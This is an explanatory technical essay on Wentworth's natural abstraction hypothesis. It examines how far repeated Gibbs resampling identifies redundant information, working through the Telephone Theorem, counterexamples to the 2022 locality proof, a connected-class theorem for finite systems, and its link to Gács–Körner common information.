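# Repeated local resampling as a way to identify natural abstractions

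## Background: abstraction, information and Gibbs sampling

The natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason why very different minds might end up with the same concepts. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It holds that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than the system itself, and that a wide variety of minds will use roughly the same small summaries. A year later, Wentworth proposed finding such summaries by repeatedly discarding one part of the system at a time and redrawing it at random, given all the other parts. Statisticians have long used this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, for another purpose. Judging what it can identify requires a little information theory and some knowledge of how the sampler works.

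### The hypothesis and the gear

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: most systems have small summaries, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and many kinds of mind converge on them. He regards the first two as empirical and hopes to settle much of the third by proving theorems. *Natural Abstractions* (Lang, Chan and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's programme, instead separates the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that the mathematics of redundant information describes those abstractions well. Resampling concerns the second claim. Even a perfect account of redundancy would leave open whether any mind uses redundant information as its concepts.

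*Abstractions as Redundant Information* (Wentworth, 2022) motivates redundancy with examples, the main one being a gear spinning in a gearbox. The gear contains an enormous number of atoms, each with its own position and velocity, but almost everything about them that affects the rest of the gearbox is captured by one number, the gear's speed of rotation. One can estimate this speed from any patch of the gear by averaging the velocities of the patch's atoms and adjusting for its distance from the axle. Someone who knows the speed can then predict the average motion of any other patch. Wentworth thinks that a concept is good, in general, because there are many places to learn it from and many places to apply it. For example, a person who has taken one pencil apart knows roughly what is inside other pencils.

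By contrast, Lang and colleagues point out that nobody could reconstruct the velocity of a single atom from a patch on the far side of the gear. Redundancy also has a limited range. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth agrees that information about the rotation speed stays localised to the gear and does not reach a person standing outside the box.

How well a patch reveals the speed depends on its size. Wentworth imagines patches of a hundred or so atoms. At room temperature an iron atom jitters at about 200 metres per second along any given direction, so an average over a hundred atoms is off by about 20 metres per second, which is faster than the rim of many gears. A cubic micrometre of iron has some 85 billion atoms, and averaging over them reduces the error to less than a millimetre per second. The gear is therefore an example of approximate redundancy,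 and the approximation is very close at any scale that matters for practical mechanics.

Even under the hypothesis, not every redundant quantity is a natural concept. Lang and colleagues note that a gear's temperature is redundant too, and so is any arbitrary weighted sum of temperature and speed, which nobody would call a natural abstraction. The natural concepts are contained in the redundant information, but something other than redundancy has to pick them out.

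### Information and independence

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

with the sum running over all the possible values. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information is the average fall in that uncertainty when another variable becomes known:

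I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the entropy that X still has, on average, for someone who knows Y. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and phones in the result, over a line so bad that the listener hears the wrong side one time in ten. Before the call the listener lacks 1 bit. After it the listener still lacks 0.47, so the report carries 0.53 bits about the coin. The quantity is symmetric: the coin tells exactly as much about the report. It is zero when the two variables are independent and only then.

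If the listener passes the report on to a third person over an equally bad line, what the third person hears agrees with the coin 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for two correct reports, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two errors that cancel) and carries 0.32 bits of information about it. Further relaying cannot recover the lost information, because later listeners learn about the coin only through the earlier reports. This is the data-processing inequality, which holds for every chain in which each link depends only on the one before it.

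The same story illustrates conditional independence. X and Z are conditionally independent given Y when, for each value of Y, learning Z does not change the probabilities of X, or p(x, z | y) = p(x | y) p(z | y). The coin and the second report are related, but someone who already has the first report learns nothing more about the coin from the second. Similarly, the motions of two distant patches of the gear are correlated because both patches are on the same rotating body, but once the rotation speed is known, the remaining jitter in one patch gives almost no information about the jitter in the other.

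Conditioning can also create dependence. For example, the outcomes of two separate fair coin tosses are independent, but given that they match, either outcome determines the other.

The hypothesis is about summaries with few dimensions, whereas the mathematics uses mutual information, which is measured in bits. The two measures can diverge. An exact real number is one-dimensional but takes infinitely many bits to write down, so two variables that share a continuous quantity exactly have infinite mutual information.

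A system with many parts needs a way of saying which parts affect one another directly, and graphs provide it. Draw a node for each part and a line between parts that interact directly. For five parts in a row, with each touching only its neighbours, the joint distribution has the form

p(x₁, …, x₅) = (1/Z) · f₁(x₁, x₂) · f₂(x₂, x₃) · f₃(x₃, x₄) · f₄(x₄, x₅).

Each f scores how well two neighbouring values go together, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The distribution *factorises over the graph*, which means it is a product of terms, each involving only parts that have lines between them. Statisticians call such a model a Markov random field. A Bayes net has arrows instead of lines, and each term is the probability of one part given the parts whose arrows point at it. The phone calls form a small Bayes net with distribution p(coin) · p(first report | coin) · p(second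 report | first report).

Factorisation is useful because it lets us read independence off the picture. In the row of five, once we know part 3, learning about parts 4 and 5 adds no information about parts 1 and 2. Part 3 is then a Markov blanket, which is a set of parts that, once known, makes the parts on one side of it independent of those on the other. The blanket for part 3 itself is parts 2 and 4. If each bit of metal in a gear interacts only with the metal next to it, a closed shell of metal is a blanket for whatever it encloses. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth pictures such shells nested one inside another and defines a part as "far away" when many blankets lie in between.

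A variable's blanket in a Bayes net can be slightly larger than the set of variables directly connected to it by arrows. In the example of the two coins and the announcement, an arrow runs from each coin to the announcement and none runs between the coins. The first coin's blanket still has to include the second, because the coins are dependent given the announcement.

### The Gibbs sampler

A joint distribution is often easy to write down but hard to sample from. With a hundred two-valued parts, there are about 10³⁰ possible states, too many for any computer to list with their probabilities. The Gibbs sampler avoids this problem by updating one part at a time. *Mixing Time Bounds for the Gibbs Sampler under Isoperimetry* (Goyal, Deligiannidis and Kantas, 2025) describes it as among the most widely used methods of its kind.

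1. Give every part a starting value.
2. Choose one part.
3. Discard its value and keep the values of all the others.
4. Work out how probable each possible value of that part is, given the others, and draw a new value with those probabilities.
5. Return to step 2.

To *resample* a part is to carry out steps 3 and 4. The probabilities in step 4 come from a joint distribution called the *base distribution*. If the base distribution factorises over a graph with few lines, step 4 takes little computation, because only the values in the part's Markov blanket affect those probabilities. The sequence of states is a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one.

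Suppose two switches are each on half the time and agree 90 per cent of the time. The base distribution gives probability 0.45 to both on, 0.45 to both off, and 0.05 to each of the two mismatches. Gibbs sampling resamples the first switch by copying the second with probability 0.9 or choosing the opposite state with probability 0.1. It then resamples the second switch from the first in the same way.

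The base distribution is *stationary* under this procedure: if the state has that distribution before a part is resampled, it has it afterwards too. The proof takes one line. Deleting part i leaves the other parts with the joint distribution they already had, p(rest). The new value arrives with probability p(xᵢ | rest). The new state therefore has probability

p(rest) × p(xᵢ | rest) = p(x₁, …, xₙ),

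which is the base distribution again. With the switches, the second is off with probability 0.5 and the first then copies it with probability 0.9, which gives 0.45 for both off, as before.

Stationarity means that if the sampler starts from a state drawn from the base distribution, the state a million steps later has exactly the same distribution. This property concerns each state by itself, so it does not guarantee that the later state retains any information about the first.

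That loss of connection is called *mixing*. If both switches start off and are resampled in turn, the first and then the second, the second switch is off with probability 0.82 after one turn each, 0.55 after five and 0.51 after ten. The long-run value is 0.5, so by then a run that began with both switches on would look almost the same. Roch's *Modern Discrete Probability* gives the general theorem that a chain with a stationary distribution converges to it from any starting state if the chain is irreducible and aperiodic. Irreducible means that the chain can get from any state to any other, and aperiodic means that its returns to a state are not limited to multiples of some fixed interval longer than one step. The mixing time is the number of steps the chain needs to come within a chosen distance of the stationary distribution from the worst starting state.

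That number can be counted in updates or in sweeps. An *update* resamples one part, and a *sweep* is as many updates as there are parts, so one sweep of a thousand-part system is a thousand updates. Confusing the two misstates a rate of loss by a factor of the number of parts, which is a serious error when the argument concerns very large systems.

The order of updating also matters. The sampler can go through the parts in a fixed order, so that a sweep updates each part exactly once, or it can pick a part at random every time, which repeats some parts and misses others. In a large system, one sweep's worth of random updates misses about 37 per cent of the parts, and with n parts it takes on the order of n log n updates to reach them all. For a thousand parts that is about 7,500 updates, or seven and a half sweeps. With the two switches, two random updates leave the second switch off with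 probability 0.905, compared with 0.82 for one ordered sweep, because half the time the second update redraws the same switch as the first.

But ordered updating is not always faster. *Comparison Theorems for the Mixing Times of Systematic and Random Scan Dynamics* (2024) cites simple examples where ordered updating is faster and others where random updating is, in each case by a factor that grows as a power of the number of parts. Both methods leave the base distribution stationary. Goyal and colleagues note that random updating is also reversible, meaning that at stationarity, moves from state x to state y are exactly as frequent as moves from y to x. Updating in a fixed order is generally not reversible, which is one reason random updating is often easier to analyse.

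Statisticians usually start a Gibbs sampler from an arbitrary state, so they treat any trace of that state in the output as an error and commonly discard the early part of a run. If the chain is slow to lose that trace, they look for a better algorithm. Lang and colleagues point out that Wentworth is instead interested in the information the chain retains, since redundancy among the parts of a system is one cause of slow chains. If many parts hold the same information, resampling any one of them copies that information back in from the rest. Wentworth therefore starts the sampler from an actual state of the system and asks how much mutual information remains between that state and one much later in the run.

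## The argument of 2022, step by step

Wentworth published the argument in February 2022, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, as two theorems with proof sketches. He claims only "physics-level rigor" and expects the proofs to contain subtle errors that a mathematician comfortable with infinite limits could fix. Others have since proved one of the steps properly, and Wentworth has withdrawn his proof of another.

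### The procedure

Wentworth runs the Gibbs sampler from an actual state of the system, resampling a randomly chosen part each time. His first example is a large collection of human genomes. Suppose we remove one and redraw it based on the rest. In most places the remaining genomes all have the same letter, so the redrawn genome will almost certainly have it too. Where 10 per cent of the others have a particular mutation, the redrawn genome has roughly a 10 per cent chance of having it. After many redraws, nobody could tell which individuals originally had the mutation. Its overall frequency changes much more slowly, because one redraw among a thousand genomes shifts it by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

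In a comment on the post, a reader reasonably asks why one person's genome in this example would give any information about another's, since the two seem to be separate draws from the same distribution. If the base distribution fixes the mutation's frequency at 10 per cent, the genomes are independent and the others have no effect on the redraw. The redundancy comes from not knowing the frequency. Suppose that every frequency was equally likely beforehand and that 10 of the 99 remaining genomes have the mutation. The redrawn genome then has it with probability 11/101, or about 10.9 per cent. If 50 of the 99 had it, the probability would be about 50.5 per cent. What counts as redundant therefore depends on the base distribution, which Wentworth takes as given. He describes himself as working inside a "God's eye" model of the world and leaves the point of view of an agent within it for later.

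Write X^0 for the starting values of all the parts, and X^t for their values after t updates. X^0 comes from the base distribution p. If update t resamples part i, then

P[X_i^t = x′ | X^(t−1) = x] = p(x′ | x_≠i),

where x_≠i stands for the values of all the parts except i. The other parts keep their values.

X^∞ stands for the values after an arbitrarily long run. The notation is slightly misleading because the parts never stop changing. The probability distribution of X^t given X^0 might settle down, though, and X^∞ is a draw from that settled distribution. Lang and colleagues define the amount of redundant information in the system as I(X^0; X^∞).

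The abstraction itself is a summary F of the starting state that satisfies

P[X^∞ | X^0] = P[X^∞ | F(X^0)].

F(X^0) predicts the long-run state as well as the complete starting state does. The equation alone doesn't force F to be small, because the complete starting state also satisfies it. Lang and colleagues suggest defining F(X^0) as the distribution P[X^∞ | X^0]. Two starting states then have the same F exactly when they lead to the same long-run distribution, so F contains only the information needed to predict that distribution. If resampling preserves only a gear's rotation, F is equivalent to the gear's rotation speed.

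### The premises and the conclusion

With this notation, the argument runs as follows.

1. A good abstraction is redundant information, which one can learn from many parts of a system and use to predict many others. (Assumed.)
2. The redundant information in a system is the information about X^0 that remains in X^∞. (Assumed, as a definition.)
3. In an infinitely large system, the distribution of X^t given X^0 settles to a limit, and the limit can depend on X^0. (Assumed.)
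4. The base distribution factorises over a graph in which each part interacts directly with only a few neighbours. (Assumed.)
5. Along a sequence of nested Markov blankets, information about the first blanket can only fall, so it approaches a limit. Whatever persists is carried by functions on which neighbouring blankets agree, at least in the limit. (Proved. This is the Telephone Theorem.)
6. The distribution of X^∞ given X^0 factorises over the same graph as the base distribution. (Sketched, with a faulty proof.)
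7. Resampling preserves any quantity on which neighbouring blankets agree. (Proved for exact agreement, sketched for agreement in the limit.)
8. Therefore, given F, the mutual information between the first blanket and the n-th falls to zero as n grows, whichever sequence of blankets one chooses. (Sketched.)

Premise 2 is weaker than premise 1 suggests. Lang and colleagues observe that information held in only two parts, such as a coin and a written record of how it landed, can survive resampling one part at a time. They suggest resampling several parts at once, so that only information held in many places survives.

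Premise 4 is a claim about physics. It holds for the gear, where metal acts directly only on adjacent metal, but not for the genomes. When the mutation's frequency is unknown, every genome is informative about every other, so no blanket separates any two and none is "far away" from the rest. The same is true of pencils. Wentworth thinks the basic idea is useful for such cases too, but the two theorems are about systems like the gear.

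### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth first published Premise 5 in 2021 in *The Telephone Theorem*, which is named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. His physical example is measuring a toaster's temperature from across the room. Each layer of air between the toaster and the thermometer is a Markov blanket, and any information about the toaster has to pass through every layer to reach the thermometer.

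Call the blankets M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on. By the data-processing inequality, I(M₀; M_n) never rises as n grows. It can't fall below zero either, so it must approach some limit, provided that it was finite to begin with. The information lost in one step is

I(M₀; M_n) − I(M₀; M_(n+1)) = I(M₀; M_n | M_(n+1)),

and all these losses together can't exceed the initial amount. If M₁ contains one bit about M₀, for instance, at most ten later steps can lose a tenth of a bit or more. Far enough along the sequence, each step loses almost nothing.

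Now suppose that some step loses exactly nothing. M_(n+1) then makes M_n useless for predicting M₀. M_n already made M_(n+1) useless, because it is a blanket. Someone who knows both therefore predicts M₀ exactly as well from either one alone, and

P[M₀ | M_n] = P[M₀ | M_(n+1)]

with probability 1. Let f_n(M_n) be the left-hand side, meaning the whole distribution over M₀ that M_n implies. The two blankets then agree on the value of this function, which Wentworth calls a deterministic constraint. It also carries everything that either blanket has to offer about M₀.

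Usually no step is perfect, and the losses only shrink towards zero. The formal version, which Chan proved for *Natural Abstractions*, covers this case, so premise 5 is well supported. For any Markov chain of variables that are either discrete or have probability densities, the functions f_n(M_n) converge in probability to a limit f_∞, which means the chance of missing the limit by more than any given margin goes to zero. Each f_n also keeps all the information in M_n that helps predict M₀.

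Wentworth illustrates the imperfect case with pieces of string. Someone cuts two strings to match the length of an original, with an independent error of standard deviation σ in each, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each new string, throw the old ones away, and keep doubling the number of strings this way. No generation exactly matches the one before, but the average length over generation n equals the original length plus an error with standard deviation σ√(1 − 2^(−n)). This is 0.71σ for the first generation and 0.87σ for the second, and it never exceeds σ. The averages of neighbouring generations also get closer, and those of generations 20 and 21 typically differ by about σ/1400. The average is the deterministic constraint, but it becomes deterministic only in the limit of many generations.

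The example conflicts with Wentworth's own slogan that information not perfectly conserved is completely lost. After a million generations, the original length is neither perfectly known nor completely forgotten, because the early copying errors do permanent damage and the later ones do almost none. The slogan is right about the later steps, because a chain that keeps losing a fixed fraction of its information ends up with none. For example, the phone line from the background section, which has a 10 per cent error rate, leaves 0.008 bits after ten calls.

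The strings also show that the theorem guarantees less than the intuition about redundancy suggests. Recovering the original length to within about σ requires averaging over a whole generation. A single string from generation 20 has accumulated twenty errors, so it is off by about 4.5σ. The theorem guarantees that information which travels far is available from every distant blanket taken as a whole, but not from any small patch of one, and the gear's rotation looked like a good abstraction because any small patch was enough to recover it.

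One reader, commenting under *The Telephone Theorem*, calls the mathematics "pretty tautological", arguing that f_n is just the distribution of M₀ given M_n and that the rest amounts to saying that one can't go on losing information for ever. The reader is right that the theorem doesn't produce familiar quantities such as pressure or temperature. Wentworth's example of a box of gas shows how they are supposed to arise. If the blankets are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times, chaos soon destroys most of the information in them, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume last. We know from physics that these quantities last, since the theorem shows only that long-lasting information must take the form of such constraints, not which constraints they are.

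The same comment points out that the theorem holds M₀ fixed, so its summary contains whatever information a distant blanket carries about that particular M₀. The summary may be different if we start from another part of the system or choose another sequence of blankets. Wentworth's 2022 argument is largely an attempt to remove this dependence.

### Locality after a long run

The first theorem in the 2022 argument is premise 6, which Wentworth calls "Resampler Conserves Locality". He states it for both Markov random fields and Bayes nets. For the gear, it would mean that after we account for the overall rotation, the remaining rattle of each chunk of metal still depends directly on only the chunks next to it. We could then study one part of the gear without knowing the details of the rest.

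Wentworth's proof combines three facts. Resampling a part leaves the long-run distribution given X^0 unchanged. Resampling a part uses only the values of its neighbours. Given the values of all the other parts, the new value does not depend on the starting state. So in X^∞, given X^0, each part is independent of everything else once its neighbours are known. Wentworth then uses the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, a standard result, to turn this independence into a factorisation over the graph. He leaves out the proof for Bayes nets because he expects nothing new in it.

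The argument's weak point is its use of the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which requires every combination of values to have positive probability. A finite system can retain information about its start only if the run can't reach some states, and those states then have a long-run probability of zero. So the condition fails in exactly the finite systems that retain such information. Lang and colleagues report that Wentworth now considers his proof of the factorisation theorem incorrect.

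Small examples show that the statement itself can fail, not only its proof. In one example for the Bayes net version, a lamp lights only if two independent fair coins both land heads. The net has an arrow from each coin to the lamp and none between the coins. If the lamp is off at the start, redrawing it leaves it off, because the coins determine it. Redrawing a coin can never produce two heads, because the lamp is off. In the long run, the coins are therefore both tails, only the first heads, or only the second heads, with probability 1/3 each. Each coin shows heads a third of the time, so if the coins were still independent, both would show heads a ninth of the time. They never do, so the long-run distribution doesn't factorise over the original net.

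The version for undirected graphs fails in a ring of six parts. Each part is red, green or blue, neighbours always differ, and every permitted colouring is equally likely. Suppose parts 1 and 4, which are opposite each other, are both red. The two parts between them on each side are then either green–blue or blue–green, in order from part 1 to part 4. Parts 1 and 4 are a blanket between the two sides, so in the base distribution the sides are independent and have the same colour order half the time.

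Suppose now that the run starts from a colouring in which the two sides read alike. A part can change colour only when its two neighbours have the same colour, since otherwise only one colour is open to it. Each such change swaps one step round the ring in the direction red → green → blue → red with one step in the other direction, so the number of steps in the first direction minus the number in the second never changes. When parts 1 and 4 are both red, this difference is 0 if the two sides read alike and 6 or −6 if they don't. The sides therefore read alike whenever parts 1 and 4 are both red later in the run, and both readings do occur. Even someone who knows the blanket between the sides can then learn one side from the other, so locality fails.

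Both examples depend on forbidden combinations, such as a lit lamp with a coin showing tails. In a finite system with no forbidden combinations, repeated resampling eventually erases all information about the starting state. The long-run distribution is then the base distribution, so premise 6 holds, but no information survives to condition on. The theorem could therefore be both true and useful only in infinite systems.

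### One summary for every notion of distance

The second theorem is the conclusion of the argument. For any infinite sequence of nested, non-overlapping blankets B₁, B₂, … in the base distribution,

I(B₁; B_n | F(X)) → 0 as n → ∞,

where X is a state drawn from the base distribution.

To prove it, Wentworth repeats the telephone argument using the long-run distribution given X^0 instead of the base distribution. He can do this because, by premise 6, the old blankets are still blankets in the new distribution. By premise 5, any information that persists along the sequence consists of quantities on which neighbouring blankets agree. By premise 7, resampling preserves those quantities, so F already includes them. Given F, they are constant and carry no information, so nothing is left to connect B₁ with a distant B_n.

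Premise 7 is easy to check when f_n(B_n) = f_(n+1)(B_(n+1)) with probability 1. Resampling part of B_n leaves B_(n+1) unchanged, and the new value of B_n must still satisfy the equality, so f_n(B_n) doesn't change either. The same argument applies when part of B_(n+1) is resampled and B_n is left unchanged.

Lang and colleagues sketch a different argument for agreement in the limit. Each part belongs to at most one blanket, so resampling it doesn't affect any blankets further out. The limit f_∞ depends only on what happens arbitrarily far out, so it stays the same. They conclude that every telephone summary is a function of F, with a different function for each sequence of blankets, but add that they haven't formalised the sketch and can't be sure that a proof exists. As it stands, the sketch covers any finite number of updates, but X^∞ requires infinitely many, which together could alter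 every blanket.

Wentworth leaves one more step implicit. His proof concerns the state at the end of a long run, whereas the theorem concerns the system itself. Because the base distribution is stationary, X^∞ has the same distribution as X. If resampling also never changes the value of F, then fixing F at the start of the run has the same effect as fixing F in the system directly, so the result for the end state also holds for the system.

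If this argument works, it improves on the Telephone Theorem. We can surround a patch at the rim of the gear with nested shells of metal, and do the same for a patch near the axle. The Telephone Theorem gives a separate summary for each sequence of shells, with no guarantee that the two are related. The 2022 theorem gives a single summary, F, that doesn't depend on the choice of starting point or direction, and distant parts are independent given F along both sequences. A single summary for the whole system is a much better candidate for a shared concept than one that depends on the observer's position.

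The drawback is that F has to include everything that persists along any sequence. For two gears that turn independently, F includes both speeds, even when the question concerns only one of them. Collecting all the telephone summaries is also not enough to reach the conclusion, because extra knowledge can create dependence, as the lamp does for the two coins. A summary that contains the right information might also contain something that makes distant parts dependent on each other again. Premise 6 was supposed to rule this out, and no other step in the argument does.

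Wentworth describes the redundancy view and the distance view of abstraction as equivalent. The theorem, if true, implies that information that travels far survives resampling. The converse fails, at least when single parts are resampled. For example, a coin and its record can preserve a bit between them forever, even if that bit never reaches anything else in the system.

The first claim of the natural abstraction hypothesis is that a small summary captures the information relevant far away. Wentworth considered this claim "basically proven" by the two theorems, if the proofs held up. He acknowledged that he had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary, and the theorems do not limit how large F can be.

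### The infinite limit

Wentworth needs infinitely many parts (premise 3) because a finite system in which every state has positive probability eventually loses all information about its initial state. He notes that in practice the time this takes often grows exponentially with the number of parts, and he appeals to the experience of readers who have run such samplers on large models. He reasons that in an infinite model the loss is never complete.

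But the limit can be taken in at least three ways. The number of parts can go to infinity before the number of updates, the updates can go first, or both can grow together in some fixed relation. Wentworth lists all three and says that he will deal with the difficulty "mainly by ignoring" it. The choice can determine whether any information survives. If the updates go first, each finite system loses all its initial information before the next part is added, so none survives however many parts there are. Much more can survive if the parts go first. In Wentworth's example of many measurements of one stick, the measured length drifts away when the updates far outnumber the measurements, and hardly moves when the measurements far outnumber the updates.

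No method can pick uniformly at random from infinitely many parts numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The probabilities must add up to 1, but equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity. Picking some parts more often than others avoids this problem, but after any finite number of updates, all but finitely many parts still have their original values. A gear made of infinitely many chunks would keep its rotation speed through a million updates simply because the updates had missed almost all of it. A property's survival is evidence of redundancy only if the updates reach every part of the system. Giving each part its own random clock is one way to achieve this, because infinitely many parts then update in any stretch of time.

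## What survives for ever in a finite system

In a system with finitely many parts, each with finitely many possible values, these problems with limits do not arise, and we can calculate exactly how much information about the starting state survives endless resampling.

If a lamp lights only when two fair coins both land heads, the system has four equally likely states, one lit and three unlit. After a long run of resampling that starts with the lamp off, you can no longer tell which unlit state it started from, only that the lamp was off. The lamp is lit with probability 1/4, so the surviving information is 0.81 bits.

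### The connected-class theorem

A state is *possible* if the base distribution gives it a positive probability. Two possible states belong to the same *class* if you can get from one to the other by changing one part at a time, passing only through possible states. The lamp system has two classes, one with the three unlit states and one with the lit state.

Write C(X) for the class that contains state X. If the starting state comes from the base distribution and the run keeps updating every part, then

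I(X^0; X^∞) = H(C(X^0)).

The proof has five steps.

1. The run never leaves its class. An update changes at most one part and cannot produce an impossible state, so each update either follows a line or leaves the state as it was.
2. The run can get from any state in a class to any other. If possible states x and y differ only in part i, redrawing part i turns x into y with probability p(y_i | x_≠i). This is positive because y is possible. A series of such moves can follow any path.
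3. The chain is aperiodic, because a redraw can always return the old value.
4. The base distribution, restricted to one class and rescaled to add up to 1, is stationary within that class.
5. By the general convergence theorem for Markov chains, the long-run distribution is therefore p(x | C). Starting states in the same class lead to the same distribution, and starting states in different classes lead to distributions with no state in common. The long-run state thus reveals the starting class exactly and reveals nothing else about the start.

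The proof works whether the parts to update are chosen at random or in a fixed order. In a fixed-order sweep, one part can change while every other redraw happens to give the old value, so the sampler can still follow any path.

The class is therefore the summary F of the 2022 argument, worked out exactly for the finite case. The theorem also explains the probabilities of 1/3 in the lamp example, because the three unlit states are equally likely in the base distribution.

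### Weak and strong redundancy

A quantity is *weakly redundant* if we can still work it out when any single part of the system is missing. It is *strongly redundant* if we can work it out from any one part alone. The post *calculating natural latents via resampling* uses approximate versions of both conditions. Its example of weak redundancy is the bias of a die, which we can estimate about as well from 999 rolls as from 1,000. For strong redundancy, it uses the temperature of a bucket of water at equilibrium, because a thermometer gives the same reading anywhere in the bucket.

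The lamp's state is weakly redundant. If the lamp is missing, its state can be worked out from the two coins, and if a coin is missing, it can be read from the lamp. The state isn't strongly redundant, because someone who sees only that the first coin landed heads can't tell whether the lamp is on.

The quantities that survive resampling for ever are exactly the weakly redundant ones. We can work out a function f of the state without part i exactly when f has the same value in any two possible states that differ only in part i, which are the states joined by a line for part i. Weak redundancy requires this for every part, so f must have the same value at both ends of every line, and therefore throughout each class. Conversely, a function that is constant on each class has the same value at both ends of every line, so it is weakly redundant. The class itself is the most detailed weakly redundant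 quantity, because all the others are functions of it.

### The coin, its record and Gács–Körner common information

Wentworth's two-variable example is a coin and its written record. If the record is always right, the only possible states are heads recorded as heads and tails recorded as tails. These states differ in both variables, so resampling one variable at a time can't turn one into the other, and 1 bit survives for ever.

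If the record can be wrong, even if it only ever misreports heads, a third state becomes possible, in which heads is recorded as tails. It differs from each of the first two states in only one part, so resampling one part at a time can now move between all three, and 0 bits survive. This happens however rare the errors are. A record that is wrong one time in a billion carries more than 0.9999999 bits about the coin, but an endless run still loses all of that information, even if slowly.

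For two variables, this calculation is more than fifty years old. In 1973 the information theorists Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much two random variables have in common, in the strict sense of something that each determines on its own. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, define the quantity as

K(X; Y) = max H(W), where W = f(X) = g(Y).

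So W is the most informative label that two people can be certain to agree on when one computes it from X and the other from Y. Karakasis and Saad give the example of two camera systems at a road junction that sort the same objects into different categories. System A labels every car "car", while system B distinguishes sedans from SUVs. The most detailed labels the two systems can always agree on are light vehicle, heavy vehicle and person. If we resampled B's label given A's, a sedan might become an SUV, but it could never become a pedestrian.

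We can find W by drawing a different picture, which *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) describes. Put the values of X in one column and the values of Y in another, and draw a line between x and y if they can occur together. The connected pieces of this picture are the values of W. Each line in it represents a possible state of the two-part system, and two lines meet at a point when the corresponding states differ in only one part. The pieces are therefore the same as the classes of the resampling theorem, and for two parts

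I(X^0; X^∞) = K(X; Y).

This confirms Wentworth's claim, made without a full proof, that the information conserved in the two-variable case is whatever is given by functions f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) that are equal with probability 1.

Common information can't exceed mutual information, and Karakasis and Saad note that the two are equal only if X and Y are independent given W. Suppose A, B and C are independent fair bits. If X consists of A and B, and Y consists of A and C, both measures are 1 bit, namely A. But common information can be much smaller than mutual information, as Gács and Körner point out in "Common Information is Far Less Than Mutual Information". If X is instead 1 only when A and B are both 1, and Y is 1 only when A and C are both 1, X and Y have 0.07 bits of mutual information but no common information, because every combination of their values can occur. Any two jointly normal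 variables that aren't perfectly correlated also have no common information, even though their mutual information can be arbitrarily large.

More data of the same kind doesn't create common information. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) reports an earlier result, which Hans Witsenhausen extended, that even long sequences of highly correlated pairs have no common information unless both members of each pair contain some identical component. A million coins therefore have no common information with their records if each record is unreliable, just as a single coin has none with its own.

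The sudden drop from 1 bit to 0 is a known feature of the measure, which *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) describes as discontinuous. Information theorists have tried to soften it. Karakasis and Saad describe a version by Salamatian and colleagues in which a function of X counts as common if someone who knows Y has at most δ bits of uncertainty about it. If the record is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the coin's value qualifies once δ reaches 0.47 bits, but endless resampling has no such tolerance.

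Statisticians know this phenomenon as a failure of the Gibbs sampler. The textbook *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) gives an example with two numbers that are either both between 0 and 1 or both between −1 and 0. The numbers keep their starting sign for ever, so a sampler that starts with positive numbers never reaches negative ones. Redrawing each number once erases all other information about where they started. According to the book, the sampler can reach every possible state if every combination of individually possible values is jointly possible.

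Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2009) show in *Trivial intersection of σ-fields and Gibbs sampling* that for two parts X and Y, continuous or discrete, long-run averages converge to the true averages if and only if no event with probability strictly between 0 and 1 is determined by X alone and also by Y alone. One of their tools is a theorem of Burkholder and Chow about repeated estimation. If you take the best estimate of any quantity from X, then the best estimate of that result from Y, and keep alternating, the estimates converge to the best estimate of the original quantity from the information X and Y have in common. Berti and colleagues conclude that the Gibbs sampler is useless for a system with such common information, whereas Wentworth would conclude that the system contains an abstraction.

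### Parity, fixed totals and error-correcting codes

Weak and strong redundancy are the same when a system has two parts, because removing one leaves only the other, but they can differ completely when it has three. For example, three bits whose sum is always even have four possible states: 000, 011, 101 and 110. If these are equally likely, any two of the bits are independent, so one bit gives no information about another. But any two bits together determine the third, so resampling a bit always restores its old value. Each state therefore forms its own class, and all 2 bits of information in the system survive for ever.

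This is a serious problem for the word "redundant". Wentworth's motivation was that we can learn an abstraction in one place and apply it in another, but someone who has learned one of these bits can't predict either of the others. Karakasis and Saad extend common information to several variables by requiring that each variable alone determine W. That is strong redundancy, and by this measure the three bits have nothing in common. Resampling measures weak redundancy. *You can simply define redunds over collections of subsets* points out that this is redundancy among overlapping groups of parts, each containing all the parts but one. For the three bits, the groups are the three pairs, and any pair determines the whole state.

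The example also shows how large F can be. If a thousand bits are equally likely to be in any state with an even sum, the system has 999 bits of entropy and all of them survive. F is then the complete starting state, so it is no use as a summary.

Any exactly fixed total has the same effect. Suppose ten children share 20 marbles, and all 10,015,005 ways of dividing them are equally likely. If we forget how many one child has, we can recover the number by subtracting the others' marbles from 20. Resampling one child at a time therefore changes nothing, and all 23.3 bits of information about the division survive, even though nobody would call the exact division an abstraction.

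The constraint has to be exact, as an example from a comment on *natural latents the math* shows, though the commenter proposed it for a different purpose. The example draws 100 whole numbers between 1 and a million, and keeps only the draws whose sum leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by a million. If only a remainder of 0 were allowed, every number would be frozen and about 1,973 bits would survive. Allowing a remainder of 1 as well lets one number rise by one and then another fall by one. These moves connect all the possible states, so nothing survives.

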